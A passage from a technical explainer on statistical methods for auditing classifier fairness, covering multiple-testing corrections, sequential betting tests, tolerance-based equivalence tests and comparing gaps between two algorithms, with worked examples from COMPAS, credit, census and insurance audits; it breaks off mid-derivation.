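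To flag groups, Cherian and Candès compute a p-value for each one and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method. They prove that this limits the false discovery rate in large samples, even when groups overlap, if each outcome is simply right or wrong and the comparison rate is known. In tests on census data, the method was stricter than intended because few groups have a disparity exactly equal to the tolerance. With 100 cases and a limit of 10%, the false discovery rate was at most 4.5%.

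Cherian and Candès then audited COMPAS on 6,781 defendants in 48 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose FPR was more than 5 points above the average, with a false discovery rate of at most 10%. The method flagged younger African-American defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25. An audit by race alone would have missed this effect of age. When they looked for a low PPV instead, the method flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

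If the auditor does not know which groups to test, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using one half to search for groups on which the classifier seems to do badly and the other half to test them. This split keeps the search from inflating the false-alarm rate, but a test on half the data has less power than a test on all of it.

### Do corrections hide harm to small groups?

Every correction makes it harder to detect a real gap, and small groups already have the least power. Suppose a classifier has an FNR of 12% in a group with 30 positive cases and 5% in a very large comparison group. At an alpha of 0.05, an exact test is significant only if the classifier misses at least five of the 30 cases, which gives the test 29% power. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the threshold rises to seven misses and the power falls to 6%.

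*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* quotes a similar objection by Gohar and Cheng to a fairness measure that multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population. This measure can make a severe disparity look negligible because it affects few people. Corrections for multiple testing do not weight groups by population share, but in practice they can also leave small groups with little protection.

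Uncorrected tests do not protect small groups well either. In the example above, the uncorrected test still misses the gap 71% of the time. In a small group, an observed gap must be large to be significant, so any false alarm will show a large gap, and the most alarming results can easily be the least reliable. An organisation that acts on them may overlook a real gap while adjusting its classifier for a group that has none.

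The objection is still a good reason not to apply Bonferroni's correction automatically. Its strictness depends on the number of tests, which the auditor controls. Adding 180 irrelevant comparisons to a list of 20 would lower the cutoff from 0.0025 to 0.00025 and make it much easier for a classifier to pass. The audit plan should therefore list the groups and measures in advance, prioritize those where harm is most plausible, and provide for enough cases from each group to detect a difference.

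For screening many groups, the false discovery rate is usually the better standard if a flag leads to further investigation rather than directly to a penalty. The auditor can then collect new cases from the flagged groups and test them again, so most of the extra data comes from the groups that need it. If 20 groups have no true gap, uncorrected tests at 0.05 will flag one of them on average, and a second test at the same level on new data will confirm a false flag only 5% of the time.

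## Testing a deployed classifier again and again

A deployed classifier keeps receiving new cases, so an auditor can test it every month. If the true gap is zero and each month's batch contains only new cases, a test at an alpha of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% within a year and 95% within five years. An auditor who stops at the first rejection will therefore report a gap in almost every fair classifier that stays in use long enough.

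Testing all the data so far, rather than each new batch alone, slows the rise in the chance of a false alarm, because successive tests share most of their cases. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false alarm when a researcher tests accumulating data at equal intervals, each time at the 0.05 level.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm |
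|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If two groups have the same true error rate and the test is repeated as cases accumulate, the chance that z passes 1.96 at least once rises to 100% with unlimited data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) makes the same point about online experiments. The z statistic for the first 1,000 cases has a correlation of 0.5 with the one for the first 4,000, so each fourfold increase in the data is a partly new opportunity for z to pass 1.96 by chance.

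### Planning the looks in advance

Medical trials account for repeated testing by using a stricter p-value cutoff at each look. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, Pocock's cutoff is 0.029 for two looks, 0.016 for five and 0.011 for ten. The Bonferroni cutoff for ten looks would be 0.005, which is stricter than necessary because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

Pocock applies the five-look cutoff to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. An ordinary test would have rejected the hypothesis of equal response rates, but the test planned for five looks did not.

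The cutoffs can differ between tests. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, describe a plan with two tests that requires a p-value below about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end, so the final test loses hardly any power. Whether or not the cutoffs are equal, the researcher must fix the schedule in advance, which is difficult for a bank that may use a credit model for two years or ten.

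### A test by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that allows any number of looks. The auditor makes imaginary bets that the classifier treats the groups differently, and rejects equality after winning enough. To test the FNR, the auditor would take these steps:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Choose a number λ (lambda) between −1 and 1. A positive λ is a bet that group B has the higher FNR, and a larger λ is a larger bet.
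3. Take one new truly positive case from each group. Record 1 if the classifier missed it and 0 if not.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × (B's outcome − A's outcome).
5. Reject equality if the wealth has reached 1/alpha, which is 20 at an alpha of 0.05. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the wealth grows by half when the classifier misses only the group B case and halves when it misses only the group A case. Seven rounds might go like this:

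| Round | Group A case | Group B case | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Right | Missed | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Missed | Right | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Right | Missed | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Right | Missed | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Missed | Missed | 1 | 1.69 |
| 7 | Right | Missed | 1.5 | 2.53 |

The auditor would need six more wins without a loss to reach 20. A real audit would be slower, because with FNRs of 5% and 12%, about 84% of pairs leave the wealth unchanged.

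### Why the false-alarm rate stays below alpha

If the two FNRs are equal, the classifier is as likely to miss only the group B case as only the group A case. The multiplier is then 1 on average, whatever λ is, so the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the auditor plays.

Suppose 1,000 auditors test classifiers with no true gap, and each stops on reaching a wealth of 20. At any later time, their total wealth is still 1,000 on average. Nobody's wealth can be negative, so on average at most 50 of them (5%) can have reached 20. More generally, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha, a result called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check the result after every pair, stop at any time or continue for years without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

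For the argument to hold, the auditor must choose λ before seeing the outcomes it applies to. The auditor must also keep λ between −1 and 1, since a larger bet could make the wealth negative.

### How much to bet

A fixed λ of 0.5 works well if the true FNRs are 5% and 12%. If they are 5% and 6%, the auditor bets in the right direction but too much, and the wealth typically shrinks by about 0.9% per pair. The λ that makes wealth grow fastest is the true gap divided by the probability that the classifier misses exactly one case of the pair. This is about 0.44 for the larger gap and 0.10 for the smaller one.

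The auditor does not know these rates, so Chugg and colleagues adjust λ after every round with the online Newton step algorithm. λ starts at 0, stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and moves towards whichever group has fared worse so far. If one group has no new case, the auditor waits for one, then bets on the average of the cases that have accumulated from the other group, so a small group limits the speed of the whole test.

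Chugg and colleagues also add an optional last step for an auditor who runs out of data. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1, and rejects equality if the wealth is at least that number divided by alpha. At an alpha of 0.05, a wealth of 8 gives a 40% chance of rejection. This step keeps the guarantee and adds power, but is open to the same objection as the randomised version of Fisher's test.

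### The credit, census and insurance experiments

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with two ways of repeating a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels. Both test a batch of cases and collect another if the test does not reject. One uses the same alpha every time, while the other halves alpha for each batch, so that an overall alpha of 0.05 becomes 0.025 for the first batch, 0.0125 for the second and so on. These smaller alphas add up to no more than 0.05, however many batches there are.

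The credit data had a gap of 3.4 percentage points between people with and without a university education, and the census data had a gap of 9 points between people with and without a vision problem. The 9-point figure comes from the appendix; the main text gives 1.1, which is impossible for a difference between two rates. To measure false alarms, Chugg and colleagues removed the gap by adding it to the predictions for the group with the lower average.

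At any given false-alarm rate, the betting test almost always needed the fewest cases to reject. The uncorrected permutation test sometimes rejected sooner, but only with a false-alarm rate of around 50% or more. The corrected permutation test's false-alarm rate stayed within alpha, but it was slow to reject.

Halving alpha each time is a weak baseline, though, because by the tenth batch the cutoff is only 0.00005. Chugg and colleagues did not compare their test with a method that plans the number of looks in advance, such as Pocock's, which would probably have done much better for an audit with a known end date.

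In the insurance experiment, a model's average predicted risk was 23.5% for men and 17.4% for women. The samples were unrepresentative, and one sampling scheme drew 70% of people from the southwestern United States. The betting test corrects for this by giving more weight to people from undersampled regions, but large weights force the auditor to make smaller bets. The test took longer to reject than it did with representative data, but it still rejected sooner than the corrected permutation test did with representative data.

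### How long the test takes

Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs before rejection grows no faster than

(1 / gap²) × log(1 / (gap² × alpha))

apart from a constant. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly four times as many pairs, or slightly more, much as in a fixed-sample test. The constants in the proof are far too large for planning. For a gap of 7 points and an alpha of 0.05, they give more than 220,000 pairs.

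A more useful approximation, for a well-chosen λ and a gap that is not too large, is

Pairs ≈ 2 × ln(1/alpha) × P(exactly one miss in a pair) / gap²

For FNRs of 5% and 12%, this is 6.0 × 0.158 / 0.07² ≈ 190 pairs. Having to learn λ from the data increases this number.

### The price of looking at any time

An auditor who knew the size and direction of this gap could instead plan a single one-sided test, which would need 193 cases per group for 80% power. After 193 pairs, the betting test with λ fixed at 0.5 would have rejected in about 63% of audits. To reach 80%, it would need to run for up to about 290 pairs, but many audits would stop early, so the average would be about 165.

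Patra and Jha found a larger loss of power in a simulated two-group study with a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A single test planned for 400 people per group had 81% power. A test based on the same principle as the betting test, applied after every 10 people per group, detected the difference in 48% of simulations by 400 people per group and in 92% by 1,000. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.2%, because the 5% guarantee covers an unlimited number of looks and the study made at most 100. With the same 100 looks, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false alarms in 37.6% of simulations.

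*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) develops a similar test for two proportions. When the maximum sample size was set to give 80% power, the test needed about as many cases on average as Fisher's exact test. The maximum itself was larger, so an auditor has to plan for more cases than the test will usually need.

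Turner and colleagues apply their test to a real Swedish trial, which stopped early after 6 stillbirths among 1,379 women scheduled for induction at 42 weeks and none among 1,381 scheduled for 41 weeks. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.015, but it wrongly assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. The researchers did not have the order of the births, so they simulated possible orders. Using earlier estimates of the stillbirth rate and of the difference between the groups, their test stopped the trial before the sixth stillbirth in all 1,000 simulations.

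An ordinary test is better for an audit with a fixed set of cases. The betting test is more useful when cases keep arriving, the gap could be almost any size, and waiting for a planned end date would leave people exposed to a bad classifier.

An auditor may also want a running estimate of the gap. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) offers two kinds of error bound for such an estimate. Pointwise bounds hold with the stated confidence at any one time chosen in advance, but an auditor who watches them continuously is likely to see them exclude the true gap at some point. Uniform bounds are wider and hold at all times together with that same confidence.

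### When the classifier or the population changes

The true gap may change because the developer updates the classifier or different people start using it. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. They measured the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on about 1.57 million operations. Some gaps between groups changed over time. Updating the models to keep them accurate for the whole population reduced some gaps and widened others, so the results of an audit of the original version may not apply to an updated one.

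With drift, the betting test's null hypothesis is that the gap is zero at every time. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but a rejection means only that a gap existed at some point, and the developer may since have closed it. Using the census data, Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test kept its false-alarm rate within alpha and still rejected sooner than the corrected permutation test. The permutation test's false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded the intended level because shuffling is valid only if the order of the cases does not matter.

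A long fair period can delay detection. Suppose both FNRs are 8% for 400 pairs and then become 5% and 12%. With λ fixed at 0.5, the auditor's wealth will typically have fallen to about 0.0002 before the change, and reaching 20 will then take about 740 pairs instead of 200. The adaptive rule loses much less because it keeps λ near zero while there is no gap. Even so, the proof by Chugg and colleagues allows for a delay as long as the fair period. It also relies on the same group staying worse off, since a gap that keeps reversing would wipe out earlier winnings.

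The auditor can avoid the delay by restarting with a wealth of 1, which makes sense whenever the developer releases a new version. But each restart brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm. With one restart a year, the risk over ten years could be as high as 40%.

Factories have long used a different standard for open-ended monitoring. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up how far each new measurement exceeds its expected level, resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It will eventually raise a false alarm, so engineers judge it by the average time until a false alarm and by how quickly it detects a real change.

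Roy and colleagues applied CUSUM to gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients. At their main threshold, it raised 27 false alarms and missed 8 changes. The false alarms and 7 of the 8 misses came from different cohorts, even though the cohorts had the same diseases. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms in one cohort would therefore have made the misses in another worse. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in simulated 30-day monitoring, where a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive.

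### Sequential audits with limited access

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query to a classifier, or may be allowed only a limited number. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test for this situation. It tests whether the gap is more than 5 percentage points and can end in a finding of either violation or compliance. After each query, it compares how well the data fit two explanations: the best one with a gap of more than 5 points and the best one with a gap of 5 points or less. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods.

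The auditor reports a violation if the statistic reaches 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56. These limits correspond to an observed gap about 2.35 standard errors above the tolerance or 1.77 below it. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues audited neural networks that predict income from two US census data sets, ACS and Adult, comparing men with women. They ran each audit 20 times. The auditor saw only the classifier's decisions, its probability scores, or its logits (the unbounded numbers the network converts into probabilities). The table shows the average number of queries and the usual verdict for the better-trained network on each data set.

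| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349, violation | 2,157, violation | 708, violation |
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191, violation | 94, violation | 77, violation |
| ACS, true positive rate | 2.0 points | 2,711, compliant | 1,060, compliant | 3,329, inconclusive |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751, inconclusive | 2,757, inconclusive | 2,512, inconclusive |

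The number of queries depends mainly on how far the gap is from the tolerance. Using logits cut the queries for the ACS selection rate by 70% but did not help with the true positive rate. The audits with scores and logits test a different quantity, the difference between the groups' average scores or logits, and each needs its own tolerance. Some of the saving may therefore come from the choice of tolerance.

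Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim an exact false-alarm rate, because the limits come from a classical test between two fully specified hypotheses, while this test uses the rates that best fit the observed data. Testing once with a cutoff of 2.35 standard errors would give a false-alarm rate of about 1% for a classifier exactly at the tolerance, but testing after every query makes the real rate much higher.

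In the last row, the audit with decisions correctly reported a violation in 20% of the runs and was inconclusive in the other 80%. A comparison method that used all 3,362 available cases was bound to be right every time, because those cases defined the true gap. The inconclusive runs also used all 3,362 cases and ended with the same statistic, which was too small to reject the null hypothesis. The other runs reported a violation only because the statistic temporarily crossed the limit before all the cases had been used.

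## Testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, or is small enough

Most of the tests so far test the null hypothesis that the true gap is exactly zero. That hypothesis is almost certainly false for any real classifier, so whether a test rejects it depends heavily on the number of cases.

If a sample shows FNRs of 5% in group A and 7% in group B, Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.18 with 500 truly positive cases per group and below 0.0001 with 5,000 per group. A difference between 5% and 5.2% is significant with 200,000 cases per group (p = 0.004), while the much larger difference between 5% and 15% is not significant with 40 per group (p = 0.14).

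A gap can be statistically significant, meaning that chance could not readily explain it, without being practically significant, meaning large enough to matter. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined the prices that 34 car insurers quoted across Illinois. They tested whether a pricing variable was standing in for race by measuring how much its estimated effect changed when they added race to the model. The change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, but it exceeded 10%, the size they considered meaningful, for only 16.

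To test for practical significance, an auditor has to set a tolerance for the true gap.

### Three null hypotheses and the burden of proof

With a tolerance of 5 points, an auditor can choose between three null hypotheses.

| Null hypothesis | What rejection shows | Who bears the burden of proof | Likely result with too few cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is zero | The error rates differ | Whoever alleges a difference | No finding against the classifier |
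| The gap is at most 5 points | The gap exceeds the tolerance | Whoever alleges a violation | No finding against the classifier |
| The gap is at least 5 points | The gap is within the tolerance | Whoever vouches for the classifier | No clearance for the classifier |

The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to reject the null hypothesis. If the null is the second hypothesis, that the gap is within the tolerance, alpha limits the chance of wrongly concluding that the gap is too large, whereas if it is the third, that the gap exceeds the tolerance, alpha limits the chance of wrongly concluding that the gap is acceptable.

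The choice of hypothesis affects how much data a developer will want to collect. Under either of the first two, a small sample makes an unfavorable result less likely. The police evaluations that treated a non-significant difference as equitable had this problem. Under the third, a developer who collects too little data cannot pass.

Singh and colleagues recommend the second hypothesis for external audits, because rejecting it means the model is unfair. They suggest that internal auditors might prefer to switch the hypotheses, so that rejection lets them conclude the model is fair. But Huang and Hooker want regulators to use the third hypothesis and make the firm prove compliance.

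Both positions are reasonable because outside auditors differ in what they can demand. A journalist who has paid for a few hundred queries has to support an accusation and cannot make the company supply more data. A regulator can make approval conditional on evidence, which the firm can usually collect most easily. A developer may prefer the third hypothesis when reassuring itself but the second when defending itself in public, which is a reason not to let the developer choose.

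### Two one-sided tests

The standard way to test the third hypothesis is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Huang and Hooker trace to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann on comparing drugs. In the example audit, the observed gap was 7 points, with an unpooled standard error of 3.6. With a tolerance of 5 points and an alpha of 0.05, the steps are:

1. Test whether group B's FNR could be 5 or more points lower than group A's. Here z = (7 + 5) / 3.6 = 3.3, well above the 1.64 needed, so the auditor rejects this possibility (p = 0.0004).
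2. Test whether group B's FNR could be 5 or more points higher. Here z = (7 − 5) / 3.6 = 0.56. Rejection requires −1.64 or lower, so the auditor cannot reject this possibility (p = 0.71).
3. Conclude that the rates are nearly equal only if both tests reject. In this audit, they do not.

The auditor does not have to divide alpha between the two tests. If the true gap is 5 points or more in one direction, the auditor can wrongly conclude that it is small enough only if the test for that direction rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time.

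Equivalently, we can conclude that the rates are nearly equal if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. The level is 90% instead of 95% because each end of the interval corresponds to a one-sided test at 5%. The interval for the example runs from 1.1 to 12.9 points, far beyond the tolerance of 5 points.

The audit also doesn't show that the gap exceeds the tolerance. For the null hypothesis that group B's FNR is at most 5 points higher, z is again 0.56, but now only a large positive value counts as evidence against the null, and the p-value is 0.29. A regulator who required an observed gap of at least 5 points and a p-value below 0.05 from Pearson's test of a zero gap would flag this classifier, although its true gap could easily be 2 or 3 points.

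Huang and Hooker's audit protocol has three possible verdicts. A classifier passes if the whole interval is inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the auditor reports insufficient information, which does not count as a pass. The table applies this rule to several possible audits, using 90% intervals and a tolerance of 5 points.

| Cases per group | Observed FNRs | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict |
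|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% and 15% | No | −0.9 to 20.9 | Insufficient information |
| 500 | 5% and 7% | No | −0.5 to 4.5 | Pass |
| 5,000 | 5% and 7% | Yes | 1.2 to 2.8 | Pass |
| 200 and 100 | 5% and 12% | Yes | 1.1 to 12.9 | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 5% and 12% | Yes | 5.6 to 8.4 | Fail |

The first two audits get the same result in a test for a zero gap but quite different results here, and the same is true of the last three. More data narrows the interval without changing the standard, so a classifier with a small true gap becomes more likely to pass.

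If only one direction matters, the auditor can run a non-inferiority test, which is only the second of the two one-sided tests. It can show that the classifier is not much worse for group B, but it does not test whether the classifier is much worse for group A.

### How many cases near-equality takes

The sample-size formula is similar to the one for detecting a gap, but the denominator is now the distance between the true gap and the tolerance:

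N = (z_alpha + z_power)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (tolerance − true gap)²

Here z_alpha is 1.64 because each test is one-sided. For 80% power, z_power is 0.84 if the true gap is clearly on one side of zero. If the true gap is exactly zero, either test could fail, so each can fail only 10% of the time and z_power rises to 1.28. The table gives the number of truly positive cases per group when the two FNRs average 8%.

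| Tolerance | True gap of zero | True gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 505 | 1,010 |
| 3 points | 1,401 | 9,088 |
| 2 points | 3,152 | Impossible |

Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 460 cases per group. Showing that the gap is under 5 points takes only slightly more if the classifier has no gap at all. It takes far more if the classifier has a small gap, and if the true gap equals the 5-point tolerance, no sample size gives 80% power.

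Huang and Hooker's formula uses 0.84 throughout. If the true gap is zero and the tolerance is 5 points, it would give 364 cases per group, and the actual power with that sample would be about 60%.

Proving a violation can require even more data. If the true FNRs are 5% and 12%, a one-sided test needs 193 cases per group to show that there is a gap, but an accuser who has to show that the gap exceeds 5 percentage points needs 2,367, about 12 times as many.

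### Borrowing from drug regulation

Lo, Datta and Salami (2024), in *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing*, object to the fixed thresholds that many fairness tools apply without a statistical test. Fairness measures are estimated from limited samples, so it is often unclear whether a model that narrowly meets or misses a threshold should pass. In an audit the size of the example, a classifier with true FNRs of 5% and 12% would meet a 5-point limit on the gap roughly 30% of the time, and one with no true gap would exceed it about one time in eight.

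Lo and colleagues propose a significance test and a power calculation based on the methods for establishing bioequivalence. To sell a generic drug, a company has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. The usual limits, which are the defaults in Pumas' *Bioequivalence Power Introduction*, are 0.80 and 1.25 for the ratio of the two drugs' averages, at an alpha of 0.05. *Post hoc Power*, a page by the bioequivalence consultancy BEBAC, explains that regulators accept bioequivalence only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within these limits, so a company can fail because its estimate is too uncertain.

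Drug researchers tried and abandoned a rule called the "power approach", under which a drug passed if a test found no significant difference and had at least 80% power to detect a difference of 20%. Applied to fairness, this rule can pass a classifier without evidence that its error rates are nearly equal. With 460 cases per group and FNRs averaging 8%, an observed gap of 3.4 points is not significant and the power to detect a gap of 5 points is about 80%, so the classifier passes, but the 90% interval extends beyond 5 points, to 6.3. The rule can also fail a classifier with a small gap because the sample is large. With 5,000 cases per group, an observed gap of 1.5 points is significant and the classifier fails, although the 90% interval runs only from 0.6 to 2.4 points.

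### The Anterior evaluation

In the insurance audit from the first section, Selvaraj and colleagues used a tolerance of 5 percentage points in either direction, which they describe as the smallest difference considered material in this work. They audited a system made by the company Anterior, using 7,166 cases under 27 sets of medical guidelines. The system either recommends approval or sends the case for human review, and they counted any disagreement with the nurses who reviewed the same case as an error.

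They used 95% intervals instead of 90%, which lowers the chance of wrongly clearing the system from 5% to 2.5%.

| Attribute | Cases in each group | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 3,961 women, 2,544 men | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Age | 2,241 aged 22–50, 4,545 older | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Type of insurance, as a proxy for income | 358 low, 1,571 high | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Race | 164 non-white, 757 white | −4.8 to 3.7 |

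All four intervals are within the tolerance, but Selvaraj and colleagues treat the result for race as inconclusive, partly because of the low power mentioned in the first section (0.51 for a gap of 5 points). This reasoning is left over from the power approach. The 0.51 figure is for a test of a zero gap. In an equivalence test, low power makes it harder for a classifier to pass and doesn't raise the chance that it passes wrongly.

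Selvaraj and colleagues' other reason is better. Some guidelines produce more errors than others, so they also compared the groups after adjusting for the guideline and one other attribute. All three adjusted intervals for race crossed the tolerance, with one reaching −5.8 points and another 5.7. Judging by their widths, 90% intervals would probably have fallen just within the tolerance, so the verdict depends on the confidence level. "Inconclusive" is still the sensible description, because there were only 11 errors among non-white patients and race was not recorded for 87% of all cases.

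Anterior's staff wrote the evaluation and chose the tolerance, and the company's reviewers supplied the decisions that counted as correct. The tolerance is generous for a system that errs in about 6% of cases, since it allows an error rate of 6% for one group and nearly 11% for another. For sex and age, the data would have supported a much stricter tolerance of 2 points. The overall error rate also combines wrongly recommended approvals with unnecessary reviews, which can delay treatment. Two groups could therefore have the same overall rate even if one had more wrongly recommended approvals and fewer unnecessary reviews than the other.

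### Certifying a violation or screening for one

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops one test to certify that a gap exceeds the tolerance and another to screen for such gaps as an early warning. The certification test's chance of a false alarm is at most alpha when the gap equals the tolerance, and approaches zero for smaller gaps as the sample grows. The screening test allows more false alarms in order to miss fewer gaps.

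They apply the certification test to COMPAS, comparing how often the "high risk" label was correct for Black and white defendants. It was correct more often for Black defendants, and the test shows with 90% confidence that the gap is at least 2.5 percentage points. The test therefore certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points.

That lower bound is too high because the calculation treats the rate for white defendants as known. In ProPublica's data, the label was correct for 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants and 505 of 854 white defendants, a gap of 3.8 points. Allowing for sampling error in both groups lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. At 95%, the data are no longer enough to establish a violation, even with a tolerance of 1 point.

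The screening tests are harder to recommend. With the paper's settings and a large sample, the more sensitive one has a false-alarm rate of 12.6% when the gap equals the tolerance, and 5% when the gap is smaller, however much data the auditor has. An ordinary one-sided test with alpha raised to 12.6% performs better. It has 69% power, compared with 62% for the screening test, against a violation that the certification test would detect half the time, and its false alarms become rare when the gap is well below the tolerance.

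### Justifying a tolerance

A tolerance needs a reason that someone outside the audit can check. Singh and colleagues suggest using the gap that existed before the classifier was deployed. If human doctors miss a disease 4 points more often in one group, a classifier with a gap of up to 4 points does not widen the difference. But this tolerance allows the classifier to continue an existing injustice.

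A tolerance can also come from existing regulation. Huang and Hooker take a 5% limit on price gaps from a draft rule in Colorado. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) stresses that auditors must be able to interpret the tolerance they choose, and turns the four-fifths rule into a limit of five-fourths on the ratio of losses or error rates. When errors are rare, this limit is far stricter than a tolerance of 5 percentage points. If group A's FNR is 5%, group B's could be at most 6.25%, and showing that a classifier with no true gap meets this limit would take about 5,200 positive cases per group.

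An auditor can also set the tolerance by considering the harm that errors cause. If a classifier screens 10,000 people in group B who have a disease, a tolerance of 5 percentage points allows up to 500 more missed diagnoses than at group A's rate. That gap may be acceptable when an error leads to an unnecessary second review, but indefensible when it is a missed cancer. The tolerance can also depend on which group has the higher error rate, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* includes a test for such unequal limits.

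The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the data. The example audit would find a violation with a tolerance of 1 point but would result in a pass with a tolerance of 13 points. Publishing the 90% interval lets readers who disagree with the tolerance apply their own.

### Does a tolerance license discrimination?

A tolerance of 5 points seems to permit a developer to treat one group worse by anything less than 5 points. The developer may also aim for the limit, as Raghavan and Kim warn about the four-fifths rule. For example, a developer could let a 1-point gap grow to 4 points in return for slightly better overall accuracy and, with enough data, still pass the test.

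A test for a zero gap can also miss gaps. With 500 cases per group and error rates of around 6%, it will miss a 4-point gap more than 20% of the time. It misses the gap because the auditor could not afford more cases, not because anyone decided that the gap was acceptable. People can at least challenge a stated tolerance. But failing to detect a gap is different from approving it, and a developer who knows about a 4-point gap cannot excuse it by pointing to the limits of the data.

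US employment law uses a threshold without treating every gap within it as acceptable. An employer whose selection ratio is above four-fifths can still be found liable. Raghavan and Kim explain that even if an employer shows that a practice with unequal effects is necessary for the business, the plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose. A fairness rule could similarly require the developer to justify or fix a classifier whose gap exceeds the tolerance, and to remove a gap within the tolerance if doing so had few drawbacks.

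## Comparing two algorithms for bias

Showing that a classifier has a fairer alternative requires comparing the two. Suppose a developer offers algorithm 2 as a replacement for the classifier in the example audit, now called algorithm 1. The auditor runs both on the same 300 truly positive cases.

| | Missed in group A (of 200) | Missed in group B (of 100) | Gap | p-value (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
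| Algorithm 1 | 10 | 12 | 7 points | 0.028 |
| Algorithm 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 points | 0.102 |

At an alpha of 0.05, the test rejects equal FNRs for algorithm 1 but not for algorithm 2. These results don't show that algorithm 1 is more biased, because neither test compared the two gaps, which differ by only 2 points, or two people in group B.

### Significant for one, not for the other

*Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* teaches this point with an invented example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern. One drug improves mice's performance by 25 seconds with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012), and another improves it by 10 seconds with the same standard error (p = 0.32). The drugs' effects differ by 15 seconds, but the standard error of that difference is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 seconds, so the p-value for the comparison is about 0.29.

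Very different p-values can be compatible with equal effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they come from two separate experiments of the same size, the p-value for the difference is about 0.28.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this error as very common. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* gives a real example from a painkiller trial in lame cows. Pain thresholds rose significantly in the treated cows but not in the placebo group. The researchers credited the drug in their abstract, although a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference.

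The opposite mistake is to conclude that two algorithms do not differ in bias because neither has a significant gap. Suppose one algorithm has FNRs of 5% in group A and 10% in group B, and another has 10% in A and 5% in B. If each is tested on a separate sample of 200 cases from A and 100 from B, neither gap is significant, but the gaps differ by 10 points, with a p-value of about 0.03.

Whether a test rejects the null hypothesis doesn't help rank algorithms when every test rejects. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests four models for a difference in accuracy between white and black people. The gaps range from 0.7 to 1.6 points, and the paper reports all four p-values as 0. All four models get the same verdict, although the largest gap is more than twice the smallest.

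Those p-values are also hard to believe. The test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.05 or 0.06 percentage points. Standard errors that small would require at least 500,000 people in each group, even if the models were 90% accurate. The analysis used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The significance test probably treated results that share the same people as independent.

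### Testing the difference between the gaps

The right quantity to test is the difference between the two gaps. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, define it for the FPR, and the FNR version works the same way:

Δ = (FNR of 1 in B − FNR of 1 in A) − (FNR of 2 in B − FNR of 2 in A) = 7 − 5 = 2 points

Rearranging the terms gives the same number in a more convenient form:

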